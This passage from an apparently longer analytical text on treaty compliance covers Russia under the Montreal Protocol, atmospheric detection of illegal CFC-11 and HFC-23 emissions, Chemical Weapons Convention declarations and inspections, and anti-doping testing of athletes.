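Russia's case tested how the regime would treat a large producer that did not meet its obligations. The Soviet Union had joined in 1988 as an industrialised country, without the extra time or funding that developing countries received. In 1990 Russian factories made 110,000 of the Soviet Union's 125,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances. Russia stayed within its limits until 1995, but said it had done so only because its industry had collapsed.

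Under the protocol's non-compliance procedure, a party can report another party or itself, and the secretariat can raise a case. A committee of ten parties examines the case and makes recommendations to the meeting of all the parties. That meeting can offer assistance, issue a caution or suspend rights under the treaty, including trading rights.

Werksman's *Compliance and Transition* (1996) follows Russia's case through this procedure. Russia first warned of trouble in October 1994. In May 1995 it announced that it would miss the 1996 deadline, and the committee treated the announcement as a self-report. Russia asked for up to five more years, financial help and no further trade restrictions, arguing that the Soviet collapse was an event beyond its control. The committee replied that nothing in the treaty allowed it to extend one party's deadline.

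In December 1995 the parties recommended foreign aid for Russia and imposed the export restrictions described in the previous section. Some developing countries, which competed with Russia to supply CFCs, had wanted to shut it out of their markets entirely. Russia demanded a vote, but the secretariat ruled that a single objection did not prevent consensus, and the decision passed. Russia then announced restrictions on its exports to developing countries and a licensing system to stop buyers in the former Soviet Union from reselling its chemicals.

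Russia's funding came with conditions. Russia was not eligible for the Multilateral Fund, to which it owed over $54 million, so it turned to the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. The facility released its grants in stages, and Russia had to answer the committee's questions to the secretariat's satisfaction before the second stage. The first grant was $8.6 million to replace CFCs in aerosols, with $5.6 million from the company concerned, and was meant to eliminate about a tenth of Russia's 1992 CFC consumption. Through a World Bank programme, donor governments later paid Russian producers to close their plants, and Russia's CFC production ended in December 2000.

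Werksman expected the investment to matter more than the loosely worded trade restrictions. That seems right, though the two came at the same time and no comparison isolates the effect of either. Russia was breaking the treaty and could also have withdrawn from it. As a non-party it would have lost a potentially lucrative market in developing countries, so the Article 4 bans probably helped to keep it in.

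### Would the main countries have cut anyway?

Some scholars doubt that the treaty had a serious free-rider problem to solve. Sunstein reproduces US Environmental Protection Agency estimates from the time of the negotiations, which suggest that cutting CFCs would have brought the United States a net benefit even if no other country had followed.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Treaty |
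|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The benefit estimates are disputable because they include skin cancer deaths avoided as late as 2165 and depend on a low discount rate. But 2% of the estimated benefit from acting alone would have covered the costs. The United States therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma, and Sunstein concludes that there was no incentive to defect.

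Murdoch and Sandler (1997) tested a broader version of the argument in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*. They found that countries' cuts in the late 1980s were consistent with Nash behaviour, in which each country does what is best for itself given what the others do. Richer countries cut more, as the theory of voluntary contributions predicts. Sandler and Murdoch (1994) had suggested in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* that the treaty might be more symbolic than a true case of cooperation.

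The data behind this finding are contested. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, notes that many of the emission figures were imputed, and that the imputation seems to have created a false link between income and cuts. The pattern did not hold when Wagner repeated the analysis with the figures that countries had reported to the UN. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time were acting on the older data, and that the UN figures may mislead because big producers were likely to stockpile CFCs before switching to substitutes. The concern about stockpiling is reasonable, but it does not validate a correlation that the imputation may have produced.

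Even a sound correlation would not settle how much the treaty influenced governments. Those that cut early may have been preparing for obligations they saw coming, as Sunstein acknowledges. The American aerosol ban is clearer evidence of self-interest, because it came nine years before the treaty. In 1987, European governments were still asking for a freeze, while the United States wanted cuts of 95%.

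The estimates in the table are also the best evidence that enforcement was needed. American action alone would have delayed the damage but barely reduced it by 2100, because other countries' emissions would have grown. Many of those countries had less to gain, since skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. China and India refused to join without funding. They may have exaggerated their reluctance in order to get more money, but no evidence suggests that they would have cut emissions as far or as soon without the funding.

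Sunstein's claim that nobody had an incentive to defect is also hard to reconcile with the smuggling of the 1990s. The Worldwatch Institute estimated illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 at as much as the Union could legally manufacture that year. A national interest in protecting the ozone layer did not stop individual traders from profiting by evading the rules.

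The evidence cannot show how far Europe and Japan would have phased out CFCs from self-interest alone. By the time they gave up CFCs completely, substitutes were cheaper and better than in 1987, and if Dugoua is right, the treaty was a large part of the reason.

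## Detecting secret production from the atmosphere

Governments report their own production and trade in ozone-depleting chemicals, so a secret factory does not appear in the figures. But some of what it makes leaks into the air, where scientists can measure it. In 2018, scientists announced that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again, eight years after a worldwide ban on producing it took full effect. Emissions fell back to their earlier level in 2019. Scientists have used the same method to show that the world emits far more of another gas, HFC-23, than governments report, and nobody has explained why.

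### From concentrations to emissions

Two networks supply most of the data, one run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the other an international research network called AGAGE. Many of their stations are in remote places, such as the South Pole and Cape Grim in Tasmania. Some stations analyse the air on site, while others fill canisters every week for a laboratory to analyse. The two networks' readings for CFC-11 differ by only about 0.5%.

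Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, estimate that CFC-11 lasts an average of 52 years in the atmosphere. Sunlight breaks down about 2% of it each year, so its concentration would fall at about that rate without new emissions. A slower fall means that new emissions are replacing part of the loss. Air trapped in polar snow before companies made CFC-11 contains no measurable amount of it, which rules out any major natural source.

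Emissions then follow from simple accounting:

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total amount

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas, roughly the amount of CFC-11, and sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by 0.8% in a year, or 40,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 60,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 0.5%, or 25,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 75,000 tonnes. CFC-11 declined by about 0.8% a year in 2002–2012 and about 0.5% a year in 2014–2018, and the difference of 15,000 tonnes is close to the increase in emissions that scientists calculated with more complete models.

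The true lifetime could be from 43 to 67 years, which in the example would put the amount destroyed between 116,000 and 75,000 tonnes, so the level of emissions is quite uncertain. A change in emissions is easier to establish, because an error in the lifetime affects the earlier and later estimates in much the same way. Changes in air circulation can still look like changes in emissions, so researchers use atmospheric models to allow for them. They also compare the hemispheres. The gap in CFC-11 concentration between north and south widened from 1.8 parts per trillion in 2012 to 2.9 in 2014–2017, which pointed to a new source in the north.

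To locate a source more precisely, scientists need stations downwind of industrial areas. Concentrations at a station spike when polluted air passes over. Computer models use wind data to trace the air back to where it came from, and researchers then work out which pattern of emissions would best explain the spikes. The country being monitored does not have to cooperate, since the station can be in a neighbouring state. But the method works only for areas whose air regularly reaches a station.

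### The return of CFC-11

Scientists expected CFC-11 emissions to continue after 2010 because old insulating foam in buildings and refrigerators still held a large stock of the gas, known as the bank, which leaks out over decades. They expected the leak to shrink and the atmospheric concentration to fall faster, but from 2013 the concentration fell more slowly.

Researchers were discussing the slowdown at conferences by 2016, but were unsure whether emissions or air circulation explained it. In 2018 a NOAA-led team reported that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, probably because of new production, and that at least part of the increase came from East Asia.

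A second team narrowed this down in 2019 using spikes recorded on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma Island in Japan, as some of its members describe in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China*. The team found that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than in 2008–2012, mainly from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Such estimates are uncertain, and Chipperfield and colleagues later gave the share as 60 ± 40%.

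NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives these estimates for the years before, during and after the increase:

| Period | Global emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Faster leakage from old foam could not easily account for the rise. Eastern China's emissions of two related chemicals also rose or stayed higher than expected before falling, a pattern that old foam would not have produced. The two were carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11.

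The New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also found evidence on the ground that Chinese companies were still making and using CFC-11 in 2018, though neither could tell how much. Their reports suggested that some foam makers may have used it to avoid paying for the next generation of substitutes after the treaty began to restrict the first generation, HCFCs, in 2013.

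### What stopped the emissions

Chinese authorities promised to crack down on any illegal production. In November 2018, the parties to the Montreal Protocol asked their scientific panel for a fuller report, and their technical panel concluded that the CFC-11 had most likely gone into insulating foam. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) calculated in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that global emissions fell by 18 ± 6 thousand tonnes, or about 26%, between 2018 and 2019.

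Global emissions in 2018 were about the same as in the previous four years and dropped only after the first study appeared, so exposure is a plausible cause of the drop. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of it, so emissions may also have fallen elsewhere, which would fit a response to publicity.

The regional data complicate this account, because eastern China's CFC-11 emissions were already falling in 2018, and its emissions of the two related chemicals had begun to fall a year or two before its CFC-11 emissions did. Production there therefore probably fell during 2017 and 2018, and may have started falling before publication. Ordinary inspections or a change in prices could have started the decline.

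There is little sign that sanctions played a part. The parties did not formally suspend any member's trading rights until November 2025, when they barred trade in HCFCs with North Korea, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Suspending China's right to trade CFC-11 would have achieved little, because hardly any lawful trade was left. A serious threat would have had to cover other chemicals or China's money from the Multilateral Fund. Chinese officials may have worried about such a threat, but nothing on the public record shows that they did.

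Exposure and domestic enforcement probably worked together. Wind models can trace emissions to a province but not to a factory, and only the Chinese authorities had the power to find the plants and close them. The studies showed them roughly where to look and made inaction embarrassing. This depended on a government willing to act against its own companies. If the government itself had been behind the production, the same evidence might have led only to a denial.

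### A delay of five years

The first public report came about five years after the slowdown began, and it took scientists another year to name a region. Researchers needed several years of data to separate a rise in emissions from natural variation, and in the meantime whoever was making the gas could sell it undisturbed.

The delay did little damage because ozone loss depends on how much gas builds up over decades. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the unexpected emissions totaled 120,000–440,000 tonnes by 2019 and will set back the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally, or 18 to 60 days for each of the eight years of cheating. The setback for the Antarctic ozone hole is larger, at 0.5 to 3.1 years. If total emissions had continued at the 2002–2016 average, recovery would have been delayed by about seven years in the middle latitudes and 20 years at the poles, according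 to a 2018 assessment.

The new foam added an estimated 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of gas to the bank, which will do further harm as it leaks, and nobody can recover it once it does. But lawful emissions may matter more than the violation did. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, and some of this feedstock escapes. A 2026 study, summarised by the International Institute of Refrigeration in *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, put the losses at 3.6% of production, seven times the earlier estimate. Without further controls, these emissions could delay ozone recovery in the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

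Atmospheric monitoring would also miss a smaller violation. Because nobody knows exactly how fast old foam leaks, NOAA could only estimate that emissions in 2019 were between 2,000 and 24,000 tonnes above the expected level. The excess may come from the new foam, but it could also include some continuing illegal production.

Whether secret production can be traced depends as much on its location as on its size. The 2019 team writes that it could not have located the main sources if they had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China, or in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa. No one has identified the region behind the rest of the increase.

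### The HFC-23 gap

HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for other chemicals. Without countermeasures, a plant generates 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. The Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy this by-product "to the extent practicable".

For about 20 years, governments' reports and atmospheric measurements agreed well, but in 2015 they began to diverge. A few developing countries reported destroying much more of the gas, which should have reduced emissions, but measured emissions went up. *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world emitted 14,200 tonnes in 2023, 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes more than the reports imply.

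Eastern China emitted about 5,600 tonnes in 2023, whereas the Chinese government reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. The difference accounts for about 40% of the global gap. South Korea, western Japan and north-western Europe also emitted more than they reported, but the amounts were small. Scientists have traced only 43% of global emissions to any region. They have no atmospheric estimates since 2019 for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States, all of which report generating the gas.

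Countries may be destroying less than they report, or there may be a source that nobody has identified. The parties' technical experts have looked for one without success, and chemical reactions in the air can explain at most 215 tonnes a year. Some of the reported destruction must be real, because measured emissions are about half of what they would be if HCFC-22 plants released everything. The earlier period of agreement included years when a UN carbon-credit scheme verified much of the destruction in developing countries, which may also be relevant. Montzka and colleagues do not claim that weaker verification caused the gap.

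Publicity may have helped to end the CFC-11 emissions, but it has not closed this gap. Eastern China's HFC-23 emissions fell from 8,000 tonnes in 2019 to 4,600 in 2021, then rose to 5,600 by 2023. The difference in the rules probably matters. Since 2010, almost any new production of CFC-11 for use in foam has been a violation, so evidence of production was enough to show a breach. But HFC-23 is a by-product of lawful manufacturing, and a government can argue about how much of it is practicable to destroy.

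### Disputes over monitoring and illegal trade

The parties have asked for scientific reports on HFC-23 since 2023. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they asked for more analysis at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali and encouraged governments to share emissions data voluntarily. They did not decide whether to extend regional monitoring.

Experts had identified ten possible sites for new stations in South Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and central South America. Brazil, South Africa and Vietnam had expressed interest in hosting one, and some money was available for pilot projects. At the preparatory talks in July, however, India and Saudi Arabia insisted that stations be voluntary and not be used for policing. Iran asked whether neighbouring countries within a station's range would have to agree to it. Requiring their consent would let a suspected violator veto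 the measurements, removing one of the method's main advantages. In November the parties, who had also been discussing finance, data-sharing and liability, could not settle the arrangements for host countries.

Atmospheric data help less against smuggling. They can show roughly where a gas escaped, but not who made it or who carried it across a border. Customs officers rely on licences and trade records instead. If one country records exports of 50 tonnes to another, and the other records imports of 30, 20 tonnes need explaining. Countries can also check with each other before they license a shipment, an informal procedure that came up at a 2025 session on illegal trade, according to the trade publication Refindustry.

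At the July talks, African governments proposed better tracking tools, common procedures for seizures and sanctions, and an assessment of training needs. Canada, the European Union and three other countries proposed tighter licensing, including for recycled chemicals and goods that pass through free-trade zones. They also wanted the secretariat to publicly name parties that had failed to report their data on time. India objected that naming non-compliant countries could be seen as punitive, and many developing countries said that any new measures should be voluntary. In November the parties failed to agree even on additional voluntary tools, and will take up the matter again in 2027.

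## Declarations and inspections in the chemical industry

Scientists could trace illegal CFC-11 because much of the gas ends up in the air. A chemical weapons programme can keep its products sealed until an attack, and many of the chemicals it needs have lawful buyers. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore relies on what governments declare about their chemical industries, and on inspectors who visit some of the declared sites. Any member can also demand an inspection of an undeclared site, but none has in nearly thirty years.

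### A ban on purposes

The Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose rather than by a list of substances. Under this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, Article II treats any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas on rioters, but the Convention bans its use as a method of warfare.

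Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators, notes that the criterion also covers chemicals nobody has discovered yet (Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Its breadth mattered in February 2026, when five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin that is not on any of the treaty's lists. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) replied that any toxic chemical, natural or synthetic, counts as a chemical weapon if someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people.

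Inspectors can compare a plant's stock of a toxic ingredient with its stated use, but they cannot see what the owner intends. If the plant's products require 2 tonnes of the ingredient a year and the plant holds 40, inspectors have reason to ask the manager about the excess. An owner who keeps only as much as the lawful business needs will not attract attention, even if they plan to misuse it.

### Three schedules and a fourth category

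Inspectors could not check every toxic chemical in commerce, so the Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, or schedules. The schedules determine what governments must report and which plants inspectors visit, but the ban itself also covers unlisted chemicals. A fourth category covers plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

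The table follows the descriptions of the schedules by two OPCW officials, Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The inspection figures come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The British figures are the numbers of organisations that filed declarations about the previous year, and come from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

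| Category | Lawful uses | Inspections worldwide, 2025 | British declarations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: past weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas, and other high-risk chemicals | few or none beyond research, medicine and protection | 11 | 1 |
| Schedule 2: significant risk, no large-scale commercial production | textile dyeing, flame retardants | 49 | 9 |
| Schedule 3: some risk, often made in bulk | plastics, cosmetics, cement | 10 | 0 |
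| Other organic chemical plants | much of the ordinary chemical industry | 130 | 66 |

The lists change slowly. The parties first added chemicals to Schedule 1 in 2019, 22 years after the Convention took effect. Using an unlisted poison as a weapon is already illegal, but the reporting rules for scheduled chemicals apply to it only after the parties list it.

### National declarations

Each member must pass laws that bind its own companies and set up a national authority to collect their reports. The authority sends the OPCW a declaration of the past year's activities within 90 days after the year ends. Plans for the coming year are due 90 days before it begins for Schedule 1 facilities and 60 days before for plants that handle Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals.

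Many governments miss these deadlines. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 states that declared their 2025 activities on time. For 2024, 76 states met the deadline and 25 more had filed by the end of March 2026, a year after it. The other 92 members had sent nothing. Most of them probably have no industry to declare, but the figures don't show which of them failed to file a required declaration.

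The OPCW has treated late and missing declarations as administrative problems. Trapp reports that almost a third of the initial declarations were still missing at the end of 1999, and that even the United States was late with its industry declaration. The organisation avoided the term "non-compliance", which it feared would create political animosity, and sent advisers to help governments draft laws and fill in forms. In 2013, 97 states still had to adopt some of the measures the Convention requires.

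The OPCW also compares each country's declared exports with its partners' declared imports. The figures often differ, and Rautenbach and Kumar list many innocent reasons, such as clerical errors, shipments that leave in December and arrive in January, and different ways of counting mixtures. When the OPCW finds a mismatch, it writes to both governments to ask them to check their data. Because so many discrepancies are harmless, a real diversion could easily be mistaken for a clerical error.

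### One factory from declaration to report

A hypothetical British factory makes 1,000 tonnes a year of an unlisted organic ingredient for paint. It belongs to the fourth category, which accounted for 130 of the 200 inspections in 2025. Early each year, the company enters the previous year's production in a secure government database. The British authority, which deals with about 350 organisations, combines their reports and sends them to The Hague. In 2025 it sent them on 18 March, 13 days before the deadline.

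The OPCW chooses plants in this category partly at random. If it picks the paint factory, the Convention requires it to give the British government at least 120 hours' notice, compared with at least 48 hours for a Schedule 2 plant. Government escorts accompany the inspectors to the site, where managers brief them on the plant's activities and safety rules.

The inspectors have up to 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend the inspection. They check that the plant matches its declaration and look for signs of undeclared scheduled chemicals, above all those in Schedule 1. They walk through the buildings, examine equipment, interview staff and may read records or take photographs. They sometimes take samples, as they did in 2025 at one of the three British plants they visited in this category.

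Within a day of finishing an inspection, the team gives the government its preliminary findings. The team has ten days to write a factual report, to which the government can attach comments, and the OPCW's director-general receives both within 30 days of the inspection. If something remains unclear, the director-general asks the government to explain. If the explanation is inadequate, the matter goes to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, which decides what to do. For most factories, the process ends with the report. All the British inspections in 2025 closed without unresolved issues.

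### Trade secrets and laboratory tests

A chemical company may worry that inspectors will learn its recipes, and a government may have military secrets on the same site. The Convention addresses both concerns through managed access, a set of rules that let the host limit what inspectors see without turning them away. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, or log off computers. It may also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening them all, or restrict sample analysis to testing for the presence of scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the hidden item is unrelated to chemical weapons.

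Inspectors must also protect the information they do see. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes a policy that balances the disclosure needed to show compliance against governments' legitimate concerns about sensitive information. Without this protection, governments would probably never have accepted inspections of private industry. But it also limits detection, because an instrument set to report only scheduled chemicals will miss an unlisted poison, even though the general purpose criterion bans it as a weapon.

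Samples that leave the site go to at least two designated laboratories, which must be accredited and regularly pass the OPCW's proficiency tests. The OPCW's own laboratory gives the samples new codes and sends control samples with them. If a laboratory reported a banned substance in a clean control, the OPCW would know the laboratory had made an error. OPCW staff also record who handles each sample at every stage, so that an accused government cannot easily claim tampering.

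### How often inspectors come

In the ten years to 2025, the OPCW inspected British plants in the fourth category 40 times, while the number of organisations declaring such plants fell from 91 to 66. That is roughly one visit per plant every 19 years, or a chance of about 5% in any one year. Only four of these visits took place in 2020–2022, which lowered the rate. The OPCW visited Schedule 2 plants about once every ten years.

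The worldwide rate appears similar. The OPCW carried out 200 inspections in 2025, and in the past it has counted roughly 5,000 industrial sites as open to inspection. If that count still holds, it inspects about one site in 25 each year. The 2025 inspections took place in 39 countries and met the year's target. The organisation planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. It employs at least 53 inspectors, the number who took a training course between October 2025 and March 2026.

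If a declared plant had a 5% chance of inspection each year and made something illegal for ten years, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one visit in that time, though inspectors might still miss the evidence. But routine inspections cover only declared sites, so a government that wants to cheat has good reason to use an undeclared one.

The OPCW is now also short of money. In March 2026 it warned that travel costs and insecurity might prevent it from completing the year's industry inspections. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that by November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The OPCW's new director-general told staff that operational activities would pause in December. Members can free-ride on inspections by paying late,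 since they still benefit from the checks that others fund.

### Destroying the declared stockpiles

The weapons governments declared were easier to verify than the chemical industry. Inspectors could count shells and containers, seal the stores and watch the contents be destroyed. Trapp contrasts this accounting with the spot checks required in industry, where chemicals are too varied and too widely used to track one by one.

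Eight states declared stockpiles, which totalled 72,304 tonnes according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), which is written for student delegates and reprints an OPCW paper. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) records that the last of these stockpiles was destroyed in July 2023. The United States finished last, at a plant in Kentucky where inspectors verified the disposal of leftover weapon components in October 2025.

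The destruction of these stockpiles is the Convention's clearest success, because states gave up weapons they already had. It does not show that every state declared all its weapons, and Syria failed to do so. Some older weapons also remain. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared chemical weapons that its forces left in China, about 86%.

### The challenge inspection

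The Convention covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on that country's territory, whether a factory or a military base, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

The voting rule favours inspection, because a request goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The Council can do so if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or outside the Convention's scope. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. Most other Council decisions need 28 votes.

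The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border or airport. It then has up to 36 hours to bring them to the edge of the site. The two sides may argue over the exact boundary and over managed access, but the government must let the inspectors in no later than 108 hours after they entered the country. With the minimum notice, access can therefore come as late as 120 hours, or five days, after the government is notified. In the meantime, the inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site, and chemical traces are harder to remove than papers. Once inside, the inspectors have up to 84 hours to complete their work.

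OPCW staff still train for challenge inspections, according to the OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026), but no member has ever requested one. This could be a sign that the threat of inspection has worked, just as no one has to impose a ban on trade with non-members once every country has joined. A government that knows inspectors could arrive at any site within days may decide against a secret programme, or clear up doubts before anyone makes a formal accusation.

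On the other reading, requesting a challenge inspection is too politically risky for any government. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared, and may respond by asking to inspect the accuser's own military sites. If the Council decides that the request was abusive, it can consider making the accuser pay for the inspection.

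Suppose a government is 60% sure that a rival is hiding weapons, and expects inspectors to find proof in half of such cases. An inspection then has a 30% chance of finding proof. If the government values proof at 10 and a failed inspection at −5, requesting an inspection has an expected value of 3 − 3.5, or −0.5. The government will not request one, even though it thinks the rival is probably guilty. As with punishment, each member may also prefer to let another member make the accusation.

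The record fits the second reading better, at least for doubtful cases. If deterrence were the whole explanation, governments would have few serious suspicions to pursue. But since 2018 the United States has publicly accused Iran of failing to declare everything it should have, and has not requested a challenge inspection. Members have also traded allegations about chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war. In March 2026 the OPCW called those allegations a serious concern, but said it had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action and had no authority to act on its own initiative.

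Members can also take a less confrontational route by asking one another for an explanation, using the Council as a mediator or inviting OPCW experts to visit. Trapp writes that the organisation's methods for handling compliance problems, which range from informal clarification to formal decisions, worked well until the use of chemical weapons in Syria. Members may therefore have resolved some suspicions privately.

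The threat of an inspection could still deter a large secret plant. A government with clear satellite images and a defector's testimony would run much less risk in requesting one, and a potential cheat cannot rule out that some government will obtain such evidence. However, the threat weakens the longer members leave serious accusations unpursued.

### Trade with countries outside the Convention

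Like the Montreal Protocol, the Convention restricts trade with non-parties, with stricter limits for the more dangerous chemicals.

| Chemicals | Trade between members | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, with 30 days' notice to the OPCW | banned |
| Schedule 2 | allowed, with annual reporting | banned since 29 April 2000 |
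| Schedule 3 | allowed, with annual reporting | exports allowed if the buyer's government certifies the end use |

A member may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and a state that imports them may not pass them on to a third country. The ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members began three years after the Convention took effect, which gave those states time to join. It exempts some products with low concentrations of the chemicals, and consumer goods packaged for retail sale. For Schedule 3 exports to a non-member, that state's government must name the end users and promise that nobody will resell the chemicals or use them for a prohibited purpose.

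Rautenbach and Kumar write that the trade measures have helped to promote universal membership, but give no data for this. There is some evidence from the United States, where chemical manufacturers lobbied for ratification in 1997 partly because they feared losing export business if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty days before it took effect. The trade rules gave one powerful industry a reason to support membership, but they may not have decided the vote, because security arguments also featured in the debate.

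The pressure on other countries was probably weaker than under the Montreal Protocol. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no commercial market, Schedule 2 chemicals sell in modest quantities, and non-members can still buy the high-volume chemicals in Schedule 3 with a certificate. The Convention also has no equivalent to the Protocol's threat to restrict imports of refrigerators and electronics, which put South Korea's main exports at risk. Losing some chemical imports is unlikely to outweigh the military reasons Egypt, Israel and North Korea have for staying out.

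## Testing athletes for banned drugs

Doping control officers take urine or blood samples from many leading athletes several times a year, whereas most declared chemical plants go years without an inspection. Fewer than 1% of samples test positive, yet anonymous surveys at two competitions in 2011 suggested that around half of the athletes had doped in the previous year. Critics put the share much lower, but even their figures imply that most athletes who doped were passing their tests.

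### Prizes that depend on rank

An athlete who dopes takes a medal from a particular rival, because a race has only one winner, whereas a country that keeps using CFCs does a little harm to everyone. Firms that compete for the same customers are in much the same position as athletes.

Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016) note that since the early 1990s researchers have often modelled doping as a prisoner's dilemma. Take two equally good athletes and a prize of 100. If both are clean or both dope, each has an even chance of winning, worth 50. An athlete who dopes against a clean rival is certain to win. Doping costs 20 in money and health risks. With these invented figures, the payoffs are:

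| | B stays clean | B dopes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays clean** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 80 |
| **A dopes** | A 80, B 0 | A 30, B 30 |

Each athlete gains 30 by doping, whatever the other does. If both dope, each is 20 worse off than if both had stayed clean, and neither is more likely to win. Chwang (2011) concludes that athletes should prefer a ban for everyone over permission for everyone. With this prize, neither athlete would dope if the downside exceeded 50. A larger prize raises that threshold, which makes a ban harder to enforce.

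*The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi, 2013) extended the analysis to competitions with more athletes. If prize money falls by the same amount from each place to the next, identical athletes either all dope or all abstain, because doping moves an average athlete up by the same expected number of places however many rivals dope. Other prize structures lead to different outcomes.

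### Strict liability

Under the World Anti-Doping Code, a banned substance in an athlete's sample is a violation even if the athlete did not mean to take it, a rule lawyers call strict liability. The standard ban for steroids and many other drugs is four years, but athletes who show they did not cheat deliberately can get a shorter one, and those who prove they were not at fault at all get no ban. Of the 89 sanctions that the French anti-doping agency (AFLD) imposed or athletes accepted in 2025, 32% were suspensions of four years or more, according to the agency's *Activity Report 2025* (2026).

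A doping laboratory only has to find the banned substance, while chemical weapons inspectors also have to consider intent. An athlete with a medical need for a banned drug must apply for an exemption, and few succeed. France's anti-doping agency received 283 requests in 2025, considered 21% of them admissible and granted 83% of those, or roughly 50.

The rule can also punish athletes who did nothing wrong, and the exceptions that soften it cause disputes. Athletics Illustrated's *India is the most doped country for third consecutive year* describes criticism of the bans given to the tennis players Jannik Sinner (three months) and Iga Świątek (one month), after the authorities accepted that both were exposed to the drugs by accident. Twenty-three Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug in 2021, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accepted that contaminated food was to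 blame. The US Anti-Doping Agency was among those who objected. Accepting these explanations protects athletes who may be innocent, but guilty athletes can learn to use the same explanations.

### Testing without warning

An athlete who knows the date of a test can stop taking a drug in time to pass it. Many drugs help athletes mainly during training, and the benefits can remain after the drug is no longer detectable. Testers therefore collect most samples away from competitions. World Aquatics reports that 4,073 of the 5,345 samples collected in swimming and related sports in 2025 came from out-of-competition tests. The 5,345 samples came from 1,786 athletes, an average of three each. UK Anti-Doping conducted 74% of its tests out of competition in the last three months of 2025.

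Athletes in the top testing groups must say where they will be so that testers can make surprise visits. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* reports that the highest-risk athletes in the United States must name an hour every day when testers can find them. Three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months count as a violation, even if the athlete has never tested positive. The Canadian swimmer Penny Oleksiak accepted a two-year ban for this violation in November 2025.

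A doper who expects to fail a test can miss it without penalty up to twice a year. Careless athletes miss tests too, so a missed test is weak evidence of doping. But without a penalty for repeated absences, avoiding the tester would be the easiest way to cheat.

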